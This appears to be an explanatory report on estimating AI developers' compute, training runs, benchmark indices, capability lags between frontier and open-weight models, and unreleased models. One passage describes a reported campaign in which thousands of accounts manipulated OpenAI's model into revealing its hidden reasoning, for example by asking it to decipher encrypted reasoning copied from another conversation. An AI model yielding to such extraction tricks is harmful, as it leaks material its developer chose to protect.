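OpenAI's computing power is easier to estimate because the company publishes its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It has not said whether these figures cover only computers or whole facilities. The researchers give 90 percent odds that the figures cover only computers, partly because whole-facility figures would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100-equivalents. They then assume that OpenAI added the same mix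 of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimate a fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

Anthropic's figure comes from a much weaker source, a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate a rival's capacity, so the researchers use a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. They also estimate that about half of this power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest. This gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Two Amazon campuses offer some support for it. One in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and another in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses held about 200,000. Anthropic also rents many Google and Nvidia chips elsewhere.

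The site method works best for SpaceXAI, since most of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has published chip counts. The method is also useful where sales figures are limited. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study that found a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

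Satellite images don't show who is renting a data center. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. A tracker who relied on the images would have kept counting those chips toward SpaceXAI's computing power.

### Estimating from spending

Cloud spending is a third kind of evidence, available for developers that rent their chips. The researchers had no power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so they used press reports that it spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion the next. Because Anthropic was continually adding chips, its spending rate in December was well above the year's average, and the researchers estimated it at $3.58 billion a year. An H100-equivalent cost about $1.95 an hour, or $17,100 for a year of continuous use. Dividing the spending rate by this yearly cost gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents,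 with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

Estimating computing power from spending depends on the price of compute, which varied enormously in 2026. This makes it hard to tell how much computing power a bill such as Anthropic's for the third quarter represents. On 18 November, Epoch AI put that bill, which covers compute and infrastructure, at nearly $10 billion, more than the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the whole first half of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

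A bill of close to $40 billion a year would pay for 3.4 million H100-equivalents at about $1.34 an hour each, the price under long contracts signed in 2025. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that price, the same bill would pay for only 1 million.

Anthropic's short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Some of the growth in its spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more chips, so a fourfold rise in spending does not mean a fourfold rise in computing power.

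### How well the routes agree

Evidence about sites can narrow that range. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Colossus 1 added 280,000 and Amazon's Indiana campus grew by around 200,000. The total by mid-2026 was therefore about 1.7 million, and the estimate of 1 million is too low unless Anthropic gave up a lot of capacity elsewhere.

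The estimation methods agree most closely for OpenAI. For the end of 2025, the estimate is 1.64 million H100-equivalents based on spending and 1.74 million based on power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power. The researchers prefer the power figures because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, while the spending method must convert a yearly total into a December rate.

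The evidence on Anthropic's computing power in 2025 conflicts. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on computing, yet according to the leaked memo it had about three-quarters as much computing power. Perhaps it added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because so many of its chips came from Amazon and Google. The two companies may also use different accounting methods. Until the conflict is resolved, Anthropic's 2025 figure is less certain than OpenAI's.

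### The latest estimates

Epoch AI's estimates, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Largest doubt about the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Whether its power figures cover whole facilities |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its share of Google's chips |
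| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | When the second part of Colossus 2 opened |

Epoch AI gave SpaceXAI 615,000 when it launched the dataset and later raised the figure to 635,000. The increase is probably because the newer figure allows for a one-in-three chance that some of the second part of Colossus 2 was already running.

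The intervals can also be used to estimate roughly who was ahead. If the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are unrelated, the chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is only about 60 percent. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain.

All five together had about 6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide. This matters for forecasting growth because a developer can rent chips that someone else is using for another purpose, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, instead of waiting for factories to make more.

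These estimates are nearly a year old, and figures for 2026 are scattered. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI expects this to more than triple OpenAI's computing power, since newer chips do more work per dollar. SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the middle of the year, excluding the capacity that SpaceX rented to Anthropic. Google's deal with SpaceX then took up another 280,000, although Colossus 2 is still growing.

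### From chips to a training run

The size of a developer's chip fleet indicates how much it could compute. We can estimate how much computation went into a single model by multiplying the number of chips used, each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak the chips reached (their utilisation), and the length of the training run in seconds.

Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half its 8-bit figure. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. So:

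100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Outsiders seldom know the utilisation or the exact duration. Chips lose time waiting for data from one another, and some break down. Changing these two inputs gives the following totals, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 35% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 45% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

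The highest total is about three and a half times the lowest, even though every input is plausible. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, the peak would double, and the total could be even higher.

The number of chips is often the least reliable input. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Someone who assumed that the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated its compute about threefold.

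In a summary of its research, Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls this the largest known training run. Developers may have carried out larger runs that can't be estimated from public information. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### What the total does not reveal

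A developer's total also doesn't show how it divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Anthropic's IPO filing shows this split unusually well. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. By contrast, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A developer with a smaller fleet could therefore have as much compute for research as a larger rival.

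These shares can also change quickly. Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool for all its work and doesn't disclose how it allocates them. If customer demand fell, it could move chips to research without buying more, and someone tracking sales, power and spending would not see the shift.

A developer can have a large research budget without training a very large model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. Those experiments may matter more in the long run because developers use them to find better methods.

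A count of chips also leaves out algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer whose methods were two years behind would need four times as many chips to keep up. Trackers can't easily correct for this because developers keep their best methods secret. They usually compare models' scores with their estimated training compute, but errors in either one then look like differences in efficiency.

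More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable. The likely reason is that OpenAI had found it could gain more from extra practice on tasks such as maths and programming than from a bigger first round of training on text.

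Some laws use training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. But a model trained with more compute isn't always more capable. If regulators had used training compute alone to choose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, they would probably have looked harder at GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

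A fixed threshold also becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. While training compute grows fivefold a year, a typical frontier run at a fifth of the threshold will reach it a year later, so the law covers more and more models whether or not they are especially dangerous. Better methods also let developers build models below the threshold that are as capable as earlier models above it. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but makes the second worse.

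Outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a model had passed the limit. A run on 32,000 H100s, with the same range of utilisation and duration as before, would use between 0.4 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold. The developer can calculate the total from its logs, so a regulator needs those logs or the right to inspect them.

A FLOP threshold is still useful because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must report to a regulator and when, provided regulators use other criteria to decide which models are dangerous. The AI Act allows for this, since the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

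## Comparing models and measuring a lead

To decide which models are dangerous, a regulator needs to know what each model can do, and much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. Two benchmarks often rank the same models differently. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes two tests of hacking skill. On the first, which asks a model to build attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. On the second, a collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led 70.5 to 65.6, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

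Comparing models by their average scores can mislead. Few models are run on every test, so a model that wasn't run on the hard ones would have an inflated average. An average also gives five more points on an easy test the same weight as five more on a test that almost no model can do.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, deals with both problems by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

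expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50 percent, a model at 155 should score 73 percent, and a model at 160 should score 88 percent. The curve flattens near the top. Going from 170 to 175 adds only about one percentage point, which is why a saturated benchmark can't separate the best models. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve will probably saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range.

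Nobody observes C or D directly, so a computer searches for the set of values that best reproduces all the scores in the data. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both tests, because its scores show how much harder one test is than the other. Epoch AI describes this as stitching the benchmarks together. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

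To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers draw a new set of scores at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refit the whole statistical model. They do this 500 times and measure how much each AI model's result varies. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with a 90 percent interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

The index changes as Epoch AI adds tests and models. In July, Bogaart and colleagues reported that it included seven newly added benchmarks. Adding data can shift the scores of old models, so trackers should record which edition a score came from. They should also check who calculated it. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page of notes, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the two versions, so ECI figures from Anthropic and Epoch AI shouldn't be compared directly.

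Equal steps on the scale also may not be equal steps in ability. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions fix those distances. This problem matters little for a ranking, which only needs the order to be right, but it matters a lot for anyone who subtracts one score from another.

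### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then through June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Some of these changes were tiny. OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead from o3 with a score of 147.5 against 147.1, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, both well within the margin of error. Epoch AI counted a model as the new leader if its score was higher by any amount, and says that several leads would have been moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant increases.

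Re-estimating scores can even change which model leads. In the data behind the seven-week figure, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, the re-estimated scores had Fable 5 ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. Both models had been out since before July, so the order changed because the estimates were revised.

The leading company changed less often than the leading model. The September scores also give 17 new leaders through June 2026, but eight of them replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI held first place for about 80 percent of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the rest. Someone who heard only that the lead changes every seven weeks might picture a much more even contest.

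### Two ways to measure a lag

A tracker can express a follower's distance from the leader in points or in time. Time is easier to use in planning, but there are at least two reasonable ways to calculate it, and they can give very different results.

Suppose a follower releases a model on 3 September 2026 that scores 158.6 on the ECI, and the leader's best model scores 167.

The first method measures the lag from the date when the frontier first reached the follower's score. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, the best model before 23 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.9. On that day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, at 158.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3. The follower therefore reached its score 133 days after the frontier did, a lag of about 4.4 months.

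The second method divides the gap by the usual speed of progress. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) that each set a record for such models between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. The calculation is then:

(167 − 158.6) / 14 = 0.6 years, or about 7.2 months

The 2.8-month difference has two causes. First, real progress comes in jumps, which the trend line smooths out. The line passed 158.6 in the middle of March, but the actual frontier didn't get there until 23 April, which accounts for about 1.3 months. Second, the leader is 1.7 points above the line, which stands at 165.3 on 3 September, and that gap equals another 1.5 months of progress at the usual speed.

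Looking back measures how long the follower took to match something the leader could already do. The division is more useful for estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, but it gives the right answer only if the follower also improves by 14 points a year. At 10 points a year the follower would need 10 months, and at 20 points a year it would need five.

Each method has a weakness. A trivial difference in scores can make the look-back date jump. In the September data, GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, had risen to 158.55. A follower at 158.6 would still have a lag of 4.4 months, while one at 158.5 would have a lag of six months. The same tenth of a point changes the other method's result by less than three days.

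The result of the division depends on the period used for the trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose by only about 11 points a year on average, and at that rate the follower would be nine months behind. The division also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which the IQ comparison gives some reason to doubt. Looking back avoids this problem because it uses only dates and the order of the scores. If a tracker has room for only one figure, the figure should at least be labeled with the method used.

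### Measured lags of open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimated the general lag of open-weight models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

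The same data can give a lag of four, six or almost seven months, depending on the method. The four-month figure treats the older leader as "not significantly better" if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5 percent of the resampled datasets. Under this rule, noisier scores can shorten the lag because they make it harder to show that the leader is better. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate raises the lag to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, which comes to almost seven months at 14 points a year.

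Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models.

A single release can also change the measured lead. By the look-back method and the September scores, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind when it came out on 16 June. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, was only 4.4 months behind, though its weights were not due until the end of July. An average over several months is less sensitive to a single release than a figure for one day, but it goes out of date sooner.

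The most detailed published comparison of models' hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with four levels of difficulty ranging from work for non-specialists to work for people with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

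The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little less than seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did not even get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier when it came out. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

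AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has only a few network simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders, so they don't show how well either model would do against a well-protected company. The researchers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is.

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so open-weight models appear to have moved closer. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce those jumps. On the Chrome attacks, CAISI's figures were 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. A four-month lag can mean a small or a very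 large gap in capability, depending on how much the leading models improved in those months.

A lower price can partly make up for a model's weaker skills. At list prices, AISI's network test cost about $85 a run with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked might prefer many tries with a weaker model.

The US government's evaluation of GLM-5.2, by CAISI, gives similar results. CAISI fitted its own capability scale, also based on item response theory, on which a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capabilities and to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. That puts the Chinese model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber capabilities.

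The two governments' institutes agree despite using different cyber tests, which is reassuring. Their results also suggest that a general lag is a poor substitute for a specific one. Here the general figure would have overstated the time defenders had by two months, so the shorter cyber lag is better for planning.

| Measured by | Follower and type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general, January–May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on central estimates |
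| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind US models, general, since 2023 | 7 months on average; range 4–14 |

The change in the cyber rows from four months in July to six or seven in October is not a trend, because the later figure is for a different model on a different set of tests.

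### The same model under different test conditions

To take a test, a model needs software called a harness, which passes it tasks, gives it tools, and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. Changing the harness can change the score greatly. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent on a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

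The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models, because the standard harness gives no provider special help. That seems right for measuring a lead. The higher score is still useful for judging risk, since people who want results from a model will use the best software they can get. It is a mistake to compare one company's score from a tailored harness with a rival's from the standard one and call the difference a lead in capability.

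Smaller choices about test setup also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. For the capability tests, it also used versions of the closed models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This is a fair way to compare abilities, but the public doesn't have access to those versions.

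METR's time horizon is sensitive to its set-up in another way. METR first measures how long skilled people need for a range of tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, but it may still fail at many shorter ones.

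The method needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, because a model that succeeds at nearly everything provides little evidence of where the curve crosses 50 percent. METR (2026) says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026, METR gave three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and said the figures were not robust. A tracker should record all three with the warning, because choosing one would make an unresolved measurement look like a lead or lag.

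Assumptions in the analysis also affect the results. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Anyone who compared a new model's corrected estimate with an older model's uncorrected one would have underestimated progress.

### Tests that are too easy, faulty or familiar

A saturated benchmark makes every lead look small. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the choice of test:

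| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as the best model on PortBench, which CAISI has kept private, although the model's mathematics results alone would suggest that Z.ai had caught up.

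Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. The difference doesn't necessarily mean Z.ai lied, since its claim rested on standard coding benchmarks and CAISI reproduced two of the company's other published results. Developers have more chances to prepare for public tests, on purpose or by accident. When a model does much better on public tests than on private ones, the private result is usually the better guide to how it will do on work it hasn't seen before.

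Some benchmark tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-Bench Verified problems and found this fault in at least 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the faults matter most when comparing the top models, where a few disputed problems can decide the order. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

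### Followers that learn from the leader

A follower can catch up faster by training its model on the leader's answers, a practice known as distillation. The answers give the model examples of good work, so the follower needs to run fewer experiments of its own. The leader's reasoning is even more valuable because it contains the steps as well as the result, but OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning hidden.

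Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI uncovered a coordinated attempt to extract its model's reasoning in July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. Their operators manipulated the model into showing its reasoning rather than breaking into OpenAI's databases. For example, they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decipher it in another. OpenAI later linked over 15,000 users to the campaign and said it had stopped them by 28 July. From 20 November, its terms explicitly banned using its models or their outputs to train competing systems.

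This account comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in presenting rivals as copyists, and it doesn't show how much anyone's model improved. Similar accusations go back to January 2025, when OpenAI said that competitors, including Chinese ones, were constantly trying to distil leading US models. Terms of use may not stop people who are prepared to open thousands of accounts.

Two followers with the same lag may have very different prospects. A follower that develops its own methods could overtake the leader, while one that relies on distillation needs the leader to keep releasing models and may fall back if it loses access. Its scores may also overstate its ability on the kinds of task it copied. Trackers therefore can't infer from a four-month lag whether a follower could continue without the leader. They can judge this better from tests on unfamiliar problems and evidence about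 the follower's chips and research staff.

### Why a gap can close on one measure and grow on another

Even if every model took the same sound tests under the same conditions, analysts could disagree about whether followers were catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer can depend entirely on the unit of measurement.

The researchers imagine a frontier developer that increases its spending on training compute exponentially, and a follower that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. The follower's effective compute, which counts these improvements as if they were extra chips, therefore also grows exponentially, but more slowly. If the difference between the two developers on a measure of performance shrinks to zero in the long run, the researchers call that measure "meek," because developers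 with small budgets eventually catch up on it. Otherwise they call it "mighty."

Any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark with a maximum score of 100 percent, is meek, provided that more compute never lowers performance. The leader gets close to the limit first and then has little room to improve, so the gap narrows as the follower approaches the limit too.

Measures without a limit are usually mighty. The exceptions grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some conditions on how smoothly they grow). Suppose the leader's compute after t years is bᵗ and the follower's is aᵗ, with b greater than a. The logarithms are t log b and t log a, and the difference between them keeps growing. If we take the logarithm again, the difference is constant, at log(log b / log a). A measure that grows just like the double logarithm therefore keeps a fixed gap, and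 only slower ones let the follower catch up.

The same models can appear both to converge and to diverge. Suppose tasks have many steps, and a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong. At first the leader makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of steps and the follower on 1 percent. Later the leader has cut its error rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent, and the follower has cut its rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent.

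| | Success on a 10-step task, leader and follower | Task length with a 50% chance of success, leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 99.0% and 90.4% | 693 and 69 steps |
| Later | 99.99% and 99.0% | 69,300 and 693 steps |

The gap on short tasks has shrunk from almost nine percentage points to one. But the leader can now manage tasks a hundred times as long as the follower can, up from ten times, on a measure that works like METR's time horizon. Both measures are valid. A customer who needs short jobs done reliably would hardly notice the difference between the two models, but it would matter greatly to one who wants to hand over months of work.

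The ECI is a measure of the second kind, because its scale has no upper limit and capability on it rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. A benchmark chart and an ECI chart can therefore show opposite trends for the same two companies.

The lag in months can grow while the gap in points shrinks. Suppose two developers start level, and the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year while the follower's grows fourfold. After three years, the follower has 64 times its original compute, which the leader had after 1.8 years, so the follower is 1.2 years behind. After six years it is 2.4 years behind. The lag is the same on every measure that depends only on compute and always rises with it, even where the gap in scores is vanishing, so a shrinking gap on a benchmark is not evidence that the lag is shrinking.

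Real developers fit the model only loosely. Followers raise their spending too, and leaders can keep their best methods secret, which would slow followers down. The results also describe the long run. Even on a meek measure the gap normally widens before it narrows, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time, so we can't use the theory to predict which way the gap will move next year.

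For some dangers, the harm depends mostly on whether a model passes a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, the leader's having a far better model offers little protection. The useful measurement is therefore how long followers will take to reach that level. Restrictions on chip exports can delay them but can't stop them permanently.

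Other dangers depend on the size of the gap. An attacker's success against active defenders may depend on how fast each side's models work and how well they adapt, and neither speed nor adaptability has an obvious limit. Fogelson and colleagues point out that attack and defence may also draw on different skills, so a narrowing gap in finding software flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit. A tracker would need to measure how quickly defenders can find and repair the same flaws to judge this.

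## Inferring what has not been released

The comparisons of models so far cover only models that outsiders could test, and each developer decides when to allow that. A developer may use a model internally for months, share it with a few chosen customers, or never release it, so a ranking of public models can put the wrong company first.

In April 2026, Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public. Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's Chrome test, so a ranking of only the models on general sale that spring would have left out the strongest model on that test. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic, quotes an October post by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

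### How long models stay inside a company

Developers seldom say when they began using a model, so the list of known intervals is short:

| Model | First known inside the company | General release | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Probably by October 2024 | None | Never released |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2025 | Nearly a week of extra tests; earlier use unknown |
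| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | None | Shelved |

The earliest date we have for GPT-6 Astra is that of a Reuters report on OpenAI's warning about the coming model's hacking skills, but OpenAI must have been testing the model before then. The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet became public only months later. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg, safety staff feared that the model could help people make biological weapons, and Amodei gave them time to check. They concluded that it was less capable than they had feared.

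The evidence on Claude 3.5 Opus is contradictory. In November 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* treated its absence as part of an industry-wide slowdown. A month later, SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, reported that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, Opus probably existed by October, when an improved Sonnet came out. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to withhold it. The company charged $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so few customers would have paid for the larger model if the smaller one was nearly as good.

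Uncertainty about these intervals widens any estimate of a lead:

lead between internal models = public lead + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

Suppose one company's public models are two months ahead of another's, and each company waits between one and four months to release a finished model. The real lead could be as long as five months, or the apparent leader could be a month behind. If both companies wait equally long, the real lead is also two months.

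The time from when a model first exists to when anyone can download an equivalent is the lag between their releases plus only the time the leader held its model before release. GLM-5.3 trailed the best released models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. If the closed developers had held those models for one to four months, an equivalent became free to download seven to eleven months after they first existed.

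At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, four months of progress comes to nearly five points, about as much as Claude Fable 5.2 added to the previous record.

### What an outsider can find out

Developers normally publish a system card when they release the model, so the card can reveal how they used the model internally only once it is out. They can publish risk reports at other times, assessing the dangers of their models and the safeguards against them. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that risk reports often reveal information that embarrasses the company. He also doubts that any reporting rule could stop a determined company from writing an empty report.

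Outside evaluators working inside a company can see much more. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches reports that METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, an unreleased model can still increase its developer's lead by helping to build the next one.

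Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators "employee-like access." Thezvi thinks neither has fully delivered it, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

Published research can prove that an unreleased model has an ability. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians could verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The manuscripts set a minimum for what OpenAI's best model could do in mathematics. They don't show how often it failed, and they are weak evidence of its other abilities.

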